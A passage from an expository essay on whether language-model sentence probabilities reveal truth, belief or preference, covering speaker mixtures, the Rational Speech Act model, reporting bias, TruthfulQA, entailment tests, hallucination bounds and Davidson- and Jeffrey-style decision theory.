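GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards, so the size of this error is mainly of historical interest. But the winning sentence is a question, which is neither true nor false. Questions still have log-probabilities, as do orders, greetings and half-finished sentences, even though nobody can prefer a greeting to be true.

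### Averaging over authors

Every text comes from somewhere, and who wrote it makes a large difference to what comes next. Write *u* for a sentence that someone might utter, *c* for the context and *a* for a possible author. Then

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c) \times P(u \mid a, c)$$

For each possible author, we multiply the probability that this author wrote the context by the probability that they would continue with *u*, and then add up the results. We call the possible authors, weighted by how likely each is to have written the context, the *speaker mixture*. An author here is a person in a particular frame of mind with a particular purpose, so a woman writing a complaint to an airline and the same woman writing a bedtime story count as two authors.

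*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) illustrates this with the lines "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." One possible author is a legendary Viking, and another is a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Most of the text's probability comes from authors like the Viking.

The formula is a law of probability that holds however authors are sorted into kinds, so it doesn't show whether a model infers who is writing. Andreas (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed a set of statements *A*, a third believed a different set *B*, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even statements that contradicted each other. Each article was a string of ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000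 articles, without any information about who wrote each one.

The network generated articles in roughly the same proportions, with 31 per cent fitting an *A* author, 33 per cent a *B* author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything. Five tokens into an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for *A* articles, it produced *A* statements 89 per cent of the time.

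If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, we can calculate what a perfect predictor would do. Before the first statement, the chance that it comes from *B* is 1/2. If the first statement comes from *A*, the author can't be a *B* author, and is twice as likely to be an *A* author as one who believes everything. The chance that the next statement comes from *B* is then 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. After five statements from *A*, it is 1/66. The statements in *B* have become much less probable, though we have learned nothing about whether they are true.

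In the model of writing that Andreas adopts, an author's beliefs and desires together produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. In this model, sentence probabilities, like Davidson's preferences, have both belief and desire among their causes. For example, a reviewer who writes that a kettle leaks probably believes that it leaks, and may also want a refund. Andreas admits that the model is a simplification, since some text has no particular intention behind it and some comes from automated processes.

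Product reviews are a good test because reviewers contradict one another, but each review is usually coherent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One number inside the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that number at its highest or lowest value.

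### How one author chooses a sentence

The other part of the formula, *P*(*u* | *a*, *c*), is the probability that a given author writes a given sentence. The *Rational Speech Act* model, from cognitive science, is a simple account of how speakers choose what to say. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a game. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

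The speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally. On hearing "blue", this listener rules out the green square and gives each of the two blue objects a probability of one half. On hearing "circle", he is certain. The speaker tends to choose words that would give the right object a high probability, as long as they aren't too much trouble to say. Write *f* for the facts she wants to convey. If the listener starts with no expectations, her choice follows

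$$P(u \mid f) \propto \text{Truth}(u, f) \times \text{Informativity}(u)^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(u)}$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide the results by their total to get probabilities. Truth is 1 if *u* is true given *f*, and 0 if it isn't. Informativity is 1 divided by the number of possibilities that *u* leaves open. *C*(*u*) is the penalty for saying *u*. A higher *α* means the speaker more reliably picks the best option.

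Suppose she means the blue circle. "Green" and "square" are false of it, so they score 0. "Blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. If *α* is 1 and all words take equal effort to say, she says "circle" two times out of three. Now suppose "circle" is hard for her to pronounce, which lowers its score from 1 to 1/4. "Blue" still scores 1/2, so she now says "blue" two times out of three, even though it doesn't tell the listener which object she means.

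In this formula, false sentences score zero, and true sentences are ranked by informativity and cost. "The plane is heavier than my suitcase" is true but uninformative, because it tells a listener nothing new. The cost term covers anything that makes a sentence awkward to produce. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) takes this term from a language model, which can give a sentence a low cost because it is short, is grammatical or uses frequent words.

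The truth requirement depends on what the speaker believes, so a sincerely mistaken speaker can meet it with a false sentence. In the model, a speaker who is unsure chooses the words that would bring the listener's beliefs closest to her own. Ines, for example, is 80 per cent sure that the airline will cancel her flight. If she said "The airline will cancel our flight", a literal listener would rule out the possibility that it won't, which is an infinitely bad match with her beliefs under the model. By that standard, she should say "probably". Real people are less careful, but a credence of 0.8 still needn't give a sentence any particular probability, because it may lead the author to write a different sentence.

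All this assumes a cooperative speaker. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) reports that Goodman and Stuhlmüller identified this assumption as the model's most limiting idealisation. It adds a setting for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. A speaker mixture can include honest speakers, deceptive speakers and novelists, for whom the relevant facts are those of the story.

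### Message, grammar and wording

In the game, the speaker has already decided what to talk about. Most writers could have written about something else, and this choice often matters more to a sentence's probability than anything that happens afterwards. Hu and colleagues separate it from grammar. They treat a sentence as the result of a message *m*, which the writer either puts into words correctly (*g* = 1) or garbles (*g* = 0):

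$$P(u) = \sum_{m, g} P(m) \times P(g \mid m) \times P(u \mid m, g)$$

If each message has only one correct wording and errors are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the probability of its message. The probability of a sentence with one error is roughly the probability of the intended message times the small chance of making that particular error.

Suppose writers garble one sentence in 100, and there are ten equally likely ways to garble it. Each garbled version is then about a thousandth as probable as the correct one. But if its message is 10,000 times more common than another sentence's, the garbled version still ranks above that sentence, even if that sentence is grammatical. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

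Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They used only base models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024.

They first predicted that the two log-probabilities in a pair would rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. The correlation was strong, though it generally weakened when the two sentences were less alike in meaning. They also predicted that the gap between the log-probabilities would track the gap between people's ratings of how acceptable the sentences are, and it did in both languages. They expected this link to weaken for pairs that differ more in meaning, and it did in English but not clearly in Chinese.

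The third prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. Within the original pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers pooled the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens, so that long sentences would not score lower just for being long, helped a little, as did correcting for how common each token is. Length and word frequency therefore also affect raw log-probability.

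The analysis is about grammar, but the same reasoning applies to truth. How often people express a message depends partly on whether it is true, but also on whether it is interesting, useful, funny or worth complaining about. If people often express a false message and seldom express a true one, the false sentence should have a higher probability than the true one.

### How true sentences lose

People leave some facts unwritten because they are obvious. *Reporting bias* is the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme described it in 2013, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. It adds that text may under-report that grass is green. *Event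 knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more generally that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

Measuring this bias requires a record of the facts that doesn't come from text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) therefore asked people what colours things usually are, and compared their answers with the colours given in large collections of text. The answers matched the text better for things that come in several colours than for things with one typical colour. The paper attributes this difference to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which the informativity term in the Rational Speech Act formula also expresses. If a thing is nearly always the same colour, naming the colour tells the reader little.

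Early studies found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. This suggests that such models can give better answers when asked about colours, but it doesn't follow that "Grass is green" becomes more probable in the middle of a gardening column. If gardeners rarely write it, a better predictor should give it a low probability there.

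A true sentence can also rank below a false one because the probability is split among several ways of saying the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, identified this problem in multiple-choice tests where the researcher counts the most probable option as the model's answer. If the correct option is "computer", some of the probability may go to "PC", which means the same but isn't on the list. A wrong option with no popular synonym can then score higher. They suggested adjusting each option's score for how probable the option is in that kind of task when the particular question is left out.

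*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change which option ranks first if the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the top two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the unlisted strings have 0.1 in total. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of the second option, adding it would bring that option only to 0.4.

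That condition is realistic for a test that leads the model to answer with one of the listed options, but it almost never holds for whole sentences in ordinary text. In Golan and colleagues' example, GPT-2 assigned the more probable sentence a probability of about one in 100 trillion, which leaves almost all of the probability to other strings. Some of those strings are paraphrases, and nobody can list all the paraphrases.

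Finally, people repeat things that are false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models including GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law, finance and politics. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks.

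Lin and colleagues point out that this is to be expected if the false answers come from the training text, since a larger model usually predicts that text better, including its misconceptions. Merrill and colleagues note that a language model can make false statements even if everyone who contributed to its training text wrote only what they believed.

Lin and colleagues chose questions that people get wrong, so the 58 per cent is not a general rate of truthfulness. The result also dates from 2021. Developers now use post-training to train chatbots with aims other than imitating text from the web, as Lin and colleagues recommended, so the figure does not show how a current chatbot would answer.

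### An example with mostly honest authors

Suppose the context is the start of a thread on a town's online forum. The town's tap water is safe. Of every 100 possible authors, 92 know this and 8 believe that someone has poisoned the water. Two of the 92 enjoy causing alarm and will say the water isn't safe.

| Authors | Share | Chance of writing "The tap water is safe" | Chance of writing "The tap water is poisoned" |
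|---|---|---|---|
| Know it is safe, and are honest | 90% | 0.001 | 0 |
| Believe it is poisoned, and are honest | 8% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Know it is safe, but lie | 2% | 0 | 0.05 |

The honest, well-informed authors hardly ever mention the water, because there is nothing to report. Those who think it is poisoned want to warn their neighbours. The speaker mixture formula gives

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$$

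$$P(\text{poisoned}) = 0.08 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

The log-probabilities are about −7.0 and −5.3. The false sentence is more than five times as probable as the true one, although 98 per cent of the authors write only what they believe. It would still be more probable without the liars, because the sincere 8 per cent alone contribute 0.004 to its probability.

Paraphrase explains part of the gap. Suppose the honest, well-informed authors, who outnumber the rest by nine to one, each have a 0.004 chance of saying that the water is safe, split equally among four wordings, one of which is "The tap water is safe". That wording alone contributes 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and all four together contribute 0.0036. The total is still less than 0.005 because each of the other authors is far more likely to bring the matter up.

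A model that predicted this forum perfectly would rank "The tap water is poisoned" first. A researcher who treated its ranking as a measure of belief would conclude that the townspeople think their water is poisoned, when 92 per cent of them know that it isn't. If she treated it as a measure of preference, she would conclude that they want their water to be poisoned.

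## When the more probable sentence is the true one

In the forum example, "The tap water is poisoned" was more probable than "The tap water is safe" because the people who believed it were far more likely to mention the water. Suppose instead that a laboratory has just tested the water and the thread is about the results. Everyone who posts now has a reason to mention them, so each author has, say, a 0.05 chance of writing whichever sentence they want readers to believe. The true sentence then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the false one still has 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. "The tap water is safe" is now nine times as probable as the false one, although nobody has changed their mind.

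### What has to be equal

Take two sentences, *s* and *t*, that can't both be true, and assume that authors write only what they believe. Write *b*(*s*) for the share of possible authors who believe *s*, and *r*(*s*) for the chance that one of these believers writes *s* in exactly those words. The probability of *s* is *b*(*s*) × *r*(*s*), so

$$\log P(s \mid c) - \log P(t \mid c) = \log \frac{b(s)}{b(t)} + \log \frac{r(s)}{r(t)}$$

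The first term on the right compares how many authors believe each sentence. The second covers everything else that affects what they write. In the original forum thread, if we leave out the liars, those who thought the water safe outnumbered those who thought it poisoned by 90 to 8, which adds about 2.4. But they were only a fiftieth as likely to write their sentence as the others were to write theirs, which subtracts about 3.9. In the thread about the test results, the second term is zero, so only the belief term remains.

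The second term is close to zero when the question is live, meaning that people on either side would bring it up, and when the two sentences are about equally long, interesting and natural in their wording. For the more probable sentence to be the true one, the authors also have to be sincere, since lies add to the probability of sentences their authors don't believe, and well informed enough that more of them believe the true sentence than the false one. If they are sincere but mostly mistaken, as with some of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the ranking reflects what they believe instead of what is true.

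These conditions needn't hold perfectly. If 99 authors believe the true sentence for every one who believes the false one, the true sentence is still more probable even when those who believe the false one are fifty times as likely to write down what they believe. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how many authors believe each sentence, and doesn't show how firmly any of them believes it.

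### Pairs that differ by a word or two

A researcher usually can't choose the authors, but she can choose which sentences to compare. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" begin with the same four words. The model gives those words the same log-probabilities in both sentences, so they cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The remaining difference comes from the log-probabilities of "award" and "battle", plus any difference in how likely the sentence is to stop there.

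That difference still depends partly on how common the two words are. Swapping the nouns avoids this problem, because "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words.

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) used pairs of both kinds to test base and post-trained versions of three models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. People had rated the sentences, or the events in them, for how plausible or typical they were. A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher log-probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

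| Example of a pair | Base models | Post-trained models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. / The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–97% | 93–94% | 100% |
| The actor won the award. / The actor won the battle. | 91–93% | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. / The boy tutored the nanny. | 71–82% | 71–74% | 95% |

The models did well when one of the sentences described an impossible event and less well when both events were possible and one was merely unusual. Post-training made little difference, and the changes it did make were mostly for the worse. On pairs like the nanny and the boy, it lowered Mistral's score from 82 to 73 per cent. All these models are small, with 7 billion parameters, and date from 2023, so larger and newer ones may well score higher.

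Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly which sentences were plausible, but the answers were less dependable than the log-probabilities. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance, whatever the wording of the question. The post-trained Mistral scored 84 per cent on the nanny pairs with one wording and 50 per cent with another.

Plausibility depends on what usually happens. Ranking "The nanny tutored the boy" above "The boy tutored the nanny" follows something closer to a generalisation, that nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies. The first sentence isn't true or false until we know which nanny and which boy it refers to, and if this boy was teaching his nanny Spanish, the ranking would be wrong about them.

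Context can make an otherwise absurd sentence more probable. In a second experiment, the researchers used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which is absurd after a sentence about a cute child called Anna but sensible after one about a girl who dressed up as a canary. In 90 to 99 per cent of items, depending on the model, the key word (here "beak") was more probable after the helpful sentence than after the unhelpful one. The whole sentence was more probable after the helpful one in only 76 to 84 per cent.

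The words after "beak" explain the difference. Once a model has "beak" in its input, a bright yellow tail is no longer very surprising, even in a story about Anna. In some cases the later words were more probable in Anna's story than in the one about the costume. When the whole sentence is scored, several unremarkable words can outweigh the one that made it absurd. Scoring only that word is therefore a better way to measure plausibility.

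### Dividing by an answer's usual probability

Matched pairs aren't always available. For example, the correct answer to a question may be long and the popular mistake short. Another approach is to estimate how probable each answer is without the question and correct for that probability.

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scores an answer *r* to a question *q* by

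$$\tau(r, q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})}$$

The score is the probability of an answer after the question, divided by its probability after a bare question mark. Suppose the question is which Dutch city is the seat of government, and a model gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.4 and "The Hague" 0.3. After a bare question mark, it gives "Amsterdam" 0.002 and "The Hague" 0.0005, because people mention Amsterdam more often. The scores are 200 for Amsterdam and 600 for The Hague, the correct answer. Dividing removes much of the effect of length and word frequency, because longer answers and rarer words lower both probabilities. The adjustment that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice tests has the same form.

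The idea comes from research on getting honest answers from crowds. In 2004, Drazen Prelec designed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Goel treats the texts in a model's training data as the crowd, although he notes that the theory behind such schemes doesn't carry over directly, because a trained model isn't a group of independent people with something to gain.

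He tested the method on TruthfulQA, where seven base models, versions of GPT-2 and Llama-2, chose among the answers supplied with each question. The most probable answer was right 34 to 43 per cent of the time, while the answer with the highest ratio was right 50 to 59 per cent of the time. The largest gain, for the smallest Llama-2, was from 34 to 58 per cent.

About 3.5 of the 7.6 answers to an average question are correct, so a random pick would be right a little under half the time. The method therefore raised the models from worse than chance to somewhat better than chance. For the Llama-2 models, much of the improvement came from correcting for length. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens alone raised the smallest one from 34 to 54 per cent. For GPT-2, averaging made almost no difference, while the ratio added between 9 and 16 points.

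The ratio picks the answer whose probability the question raises most, which isn't always the true one. With the smallest Llama-2, accuracy rose from 33 to 73 per cent on questions about misconceptions, but fell from 86 to 29 per cent on questions about logical falsehoods. One of the latter is "Are all real numbers real numbers?" A denial is improbable after this question but far more improbable without it, so its ratio can be high. Accuracy also fell from 75 to 8 per cent on questions about misinformation. The correct answer to many of these is "I have no comment", which has little to do with the question.

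A method could do well on TruthfulQA just by avoiding the obvious answer, so Goel also tried the ratio on two ordinary tests of common sense. It raised scores for choosing the endings of short stories by 5 to 9 points, and changed scores for choosing causes and effects by −1 to +4 points.

### Reading entailment off pairs of sentences

An interpreter also needs to know how sentences relate to one another. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues argued that one could tell which sentences entail which from the probabilities of a perfect language model, provided the text it models was written by authors of a certain kind.

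They begin with authors who pick sentences at random from those they believe. Let *x* be "I have two cats" and *y* be "I have a cat". Everyone who believes *x* also believes *y*, so after writing *x*, an author is as likely to write *y* as to write *x* again. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, then *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *x*). But an author with one cat may write *y* twice and will never follow *y* with *x*, so *P*(*y*, *x*) is lower than *P*(*y*, *y*).

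Real authors don't repeat themselves at random. The main theorem is about *Gricean speakers*, who resemble the Rational Speech Act speaker in weighing information against effort. If an author with beliefs *w* has just written *x*, the chance that she continues with *y* is

$$P(y \mid x, w) \propto e^{\alpha I(y \mid x, w) - c(y)}$$

Here *I* is the information that *y* adds for a reader who has fully absorbed *x*, and *c* is the cost of writing *y*. The author can also end the text, which adds no information but has a cost of its own. Dividing the chance of *y* by the chance of stopping gives

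$$\frac{P(y \mid x, w)}{P(\text{end} \mid x, w)} = e^{\alpha I(y \mid x, w) - c(y) + c(\text{end})}$$

If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information after *x*, whoever the author is. The information term is therefore zero, and the ratio depends only on the two costs. Because the ratio is the same for every author, it is also the same for the whole speaker mixture.

The researcher doesn't know the costs. But every sentence entails itself, so texts that repeat *y* give exactly the same ratio. We can therefore compare the two:

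$$E(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x, \text{end})} - \log \frac{P(y, y)}{P(y, \text{end})}$$

If *x* entails *y*, this score is zero. Calculating it takes four probabilities and no knowledge of what either sentence means.

According to the original theorem, a score of zero also always indicates entailment, but a later correction allows exceptions when *y* nearly contradicts *x*. When *x* doesn't entail *y*, some writers believe *x* but not *y*. They never write *y*, which lowers the average ratio. Writers who believe both are more likely to write *y* because it tells the reader something new, and this raises the average. Suppose only one writer in a hundred believes both, but *y* is so informative that she is a hundred times as likely to write it. The two effects then cancel, and the score is zero without any entailment.

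The theorem also assumes that readers take in everything at once, so writers never have a reason to repeat themselves. It requires the model's probabilities to be exactly right, even for texts such as "I have a cat. I have a cat." People rarely write such texts, so errors in their probabilities barely affect the training penalty, and training does little to correct them.

Counting sentences in a large collection of text wouldn't be a practical substitute. Merrill and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, for four-word sentences, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. But in a small artificial language with seven possible utterances, simple models trained on Gricean text gave entailed pairs scores closer to zero than other pairs.

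A more general theorem, which drops the Gricean assumption, shows that relations of meaning can be recovered from a perfect model's probabilities as long as differences in those relations affect what people write in some way. It doesn't provide a method for recovering them. Even with a complete list of entailments, an interpreter would be in roughly the same position as Davidson's interpreter after she has found the Sheffer stroke, because she would know that one sentence follows from another without knowing what either is about, such as cats.

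### The test runs backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from the smallest GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They used several large collections of English sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second.

The scores separated the entailed pairs from the others better than chance or sentence length alone, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better generally also separated the pairs better. The researchers also followed one model, Pythia-12b, through training. After about a billion tokens, its scores became much more informative on three of the collections at the same time.

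In these collections, entailed sentences tended to get higher scores than the rest, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Under the theory, an entailed sentence should be unlikely to come next because the reader already knows it. The result was broadly the same when the researchers left out contradictions, which nobody would expect to come next anyway. In sets of sentences they built around particular constructions, the reversed test worked better for "all" and "some", while the original test worked better for "and" and "or".

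People repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other texts, and looked for cases in which the first five entail the sixth. After they removed mistakes by hand, the share of such cases ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one collection of news. On their assumptions, the share for Gricean speakers would be less than 0.005 per cent.

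About 44 per cent of these sentences repeated something. One reviewer complains that his beer came with a lemon, then adds that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer saying they were disappointed after describing watery oysters in detail.

Writers may repeat themselves because readers miss things. The researchers tested this explanation by repeating the first sentence several times before the second, so that no reader could have missed it. If inattentive readers were the cause, the test should then have worked in its original direction, but it was still reversed. Repeating the sentence made the reversed test more accurate, but adding blank spaces instead also helped, so the models may just have benefited from the extra steps of computation.

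The researchers find explanation a more promising account. A reader who has seen the reasons needs less effort to understand the conclusion, so the writer has less reason to leave it out. If the reduction in effort is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely rather than less. They call the account preliminary because it doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow the original test. They also acknowledge that the models might misestimate the probabilities, in which case the reversal would be weak evidence about how people write.

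The reversal is a serious problem for a radical interpreter. The researchers could see that the test ran backwards because people who understood the sentences had already labelled the pairs. An interpreter who had only the probabilities and the theory, without those labels, would have applied the test in the wrong direction and misclassified a large share of the pairs.

### Why a well-trained model still writes falsehoods

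Even if every author were sincere and never made a mistake, a base model trained on their text would probably still write falsehoods.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

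Nobody can work out a birthday from general principles, so a learner has to come across it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts like this *arbitrary*, following earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Systematic* facts, such as sums, follow from rules, so a learner can get them right without having seen them before.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), uses the Good-Turing estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text occur only once, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements will be new. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in text has to reserve about that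 much probability for birthday statements it hasn't encountered. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

The theorem is about calibrated models. A model is calibrated if, when we group sentences by the probability it gives them, each group's total probability matches how often its sentences occur in text from the same source as the training text. A model that only answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites its training text, but both predict new text poorly.

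Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by using sentence probability as a test of truth. Let *V* be the set of valid sentences and *E* the set of plausible errors, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. The test accepts a sentence if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. We apply it to a mixture that is half valid training text and half errors picked at random, and call the share it gets wrong *m*. The theorem says that

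$$\text{error rate} \geq 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated it is at the threshold.

Each error that the test wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates it at least that often. The valid sentences that the test wrongly rejects make up a certain share of the training text, and a calibrated model must give roughly that share of its probability to sentences below the threshold. Each valid sentence there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that share, and errors account for the rest.

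Suppose the text contains only birthdays, one for each person and all equally common, and the model has learned 80 per cent of them. For the other people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The test rejects their true birthdays, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the mixture, so *m* is 0.1. With 364 errors for every valid sentence and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or about 19.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9 per cent. The model gives each of those people's true birthdays the same probability as any other date, so comparing probabilities would not help an interpreter find the true one.

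A ranking can be useful even when the error rate is high. If a model gives the right date a probability of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the other 364 dates, each wrong date has a probability of about 0.0025. The true sentence ranks first and is about forty times as probable as any other. A program that picks its answer at random according to these probabilities will still write a false date nine times out of ten.

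Later work has qualified the 2023 theorem. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) finds empirically that the bound's weights on once-seen facts and on calibration vary considerably with the model and the data, so the share of once-seen facts doesn't reliably predict how often a particular model will be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by adding an assumption about how probability is distributed over the facts.

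### What happens to desire

The conditions for the true sentence to come first don't involve what anyone wants. Desire affects a sentence's probability mainly through *r*(*s*), because people bring up what they hope for, dread or want others to do. A researcher who picks pairs with equal *r*(*s*) and *r*(*t*) therefore cancels out this effect, along with the effects of length and wording.

Suppose the passengers on Ines's flight are in a group chat, and the departure board has just changed. "The flight is off" and "The flight is on" are equally short, and the passengers are all discussing the question and can all see the board. If the board announces a cancellation, a good model of this chat should give "The flight is off" the higher probability, although hardly any of the passengers want it to be true. If the board shows a departure time instead, the model should give "The flight is on"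 the higher probability, even though the passengers' wishes haven't changed. Their honest reports of what the board says would also stay the same if half of them secretly hoped for a free night in a hotel.

The researcher could instead compare "I hope we leave tonight" with "I hope we stay here tonight". Most passengers would write the first because it is true of them, so the more probable sentence is again the true one. The researcher must already know what "I hope" means to learn from this ranking what the passengers want.

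## Davidson's tests applied to raw sentence probabilities

In the group chat about Ines's flight, what the passengers wanted did not affect which sentence was more probable. We know this from reading the chat, but Davidson's interpreter can't read it, so she has to find out from the ranking itself whether it orders sentences by preference.

Suppose she guesses that it is. She keeps the context fixed, includes the full stop when scoring each sentence, and counts *s* as preferred to *t* whenever *s* has the higher log-probability. She then proceeds as Davidson describes.

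### What any list of numbers would pass

The first of Bolker's conditions, ordering, requires the speaker's preferences to be *complete* and *transitive*. Completeness means that she can compare any two sentences. Transitivity means that if she prefers *s* to *t* and *t* to *u*, she also prefers *s* to *u*, and likewise for indifference. People can fail to meet this condition. Rabinowicz notes that we should expect intransitive indifference from someone who compares things pair by pair on several criteria at once. She may be indifferent between a first job and a second, and between the second and a third, but still prefer the first to the third.

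Log-probabilities always pass tests of completeness and transitivity, because numbers always form a complete and transitive order. A ranking of sentences by how often they contain the letter *e* would also pass. In *What Thought Requires*, another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson says that the transitivity of "longer than" has no empirical content until we settle how to tell which of two objects is longer. After that, a single failure would refute the whole theory of measuring length. No observation of a model could show that its log-probabilities are intransitive, so the interpreter learns nothing when they pass.

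The tests a model could fail are about how sentences relate to one another. One requires logically equivalent sentences to tie. Suppose "The plane will leave" has a log-probability of −18, which is a probability of about 0.000000015. "The plane will leave and the plane will leave" is equivalent to it, as is every version with more copies. If they all tied, each would have that same probability. But the probabilities of different strings can't add up to more than 1, so at most about 66 million strings could have that probability, and there is no limit to the number of equivalent versions. A model that gives a sentence any probability above zero therefore can't rank it equally with every sentence equivalent to it.

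It wouldn't help much to relax the test by ignoring sentences that nobody would ever say and requiring only that short, logically equivalent sentences be roughly equal in probability. "It is not the case that the plane will not leave" is short, but it should be far less probable than "The plane will leave" in almost any text.

### A sentence, its negation and a tautology

In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology can't rank below both a sentence and its negation, or above both. Let *s* be "The plane will leave" and ¬*s* "The plane will not leave". The tautology *T* is "The plane will leave or the plane will not leave". Take these illustrative log-probabilities:

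- *s*: −18
- ¬*s*: −24
- *T*: −35

Treating them as desirabilities and putting them into Davidson's formula for credence gives

$$\text{prob}(s) = \frac{\text{des}(T) - \text{des}(\neg s)}{\text{des}(s) - \text{des}(\neg s)} = \frac{-35 + 24}{-18 + 24} = -\frac{11}{6}$$

The formula implies that the speaker is minus 183 per cent sure that the plane will leave and 283 per cent sure that it won't. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so an interpreter who checked only the total would notice nothing wrong.

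The problem is that both *s* and ¬*s* rank above *T*, and no weighted average of two numbers is lower than both. Changing the scale doesn't help, because replacing the log-probabilities with any other numbers in the same order leaves the top of the fraction negative and the bottom positive. With the probabilities themselves, for instance, the answer is about −0.0025. Reversing the order, on the theory that the speaker prefers whatever is least probable, puts both sentences below *T*, and the formula gives −11/6 again.

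We should also expect this order from a real model. *T* begins with the same four words as *s*, so *s* ranks higher as long as a full stop is more likely to follow those words than "or the plane will not leave" is. If we leave out the full stop, *T* can never outrank *s*, because *T* is one possible continuation of *s*. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains that the probability of an unfinished string is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it.

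People do say some tautologies, and "It is what it is" may well be more common than either sentence about the plane. If the interpreter uses that as her tautology, both sentences rank below it, which Jeffrey's theory also forbids.

### "Or" and the search for "not both"

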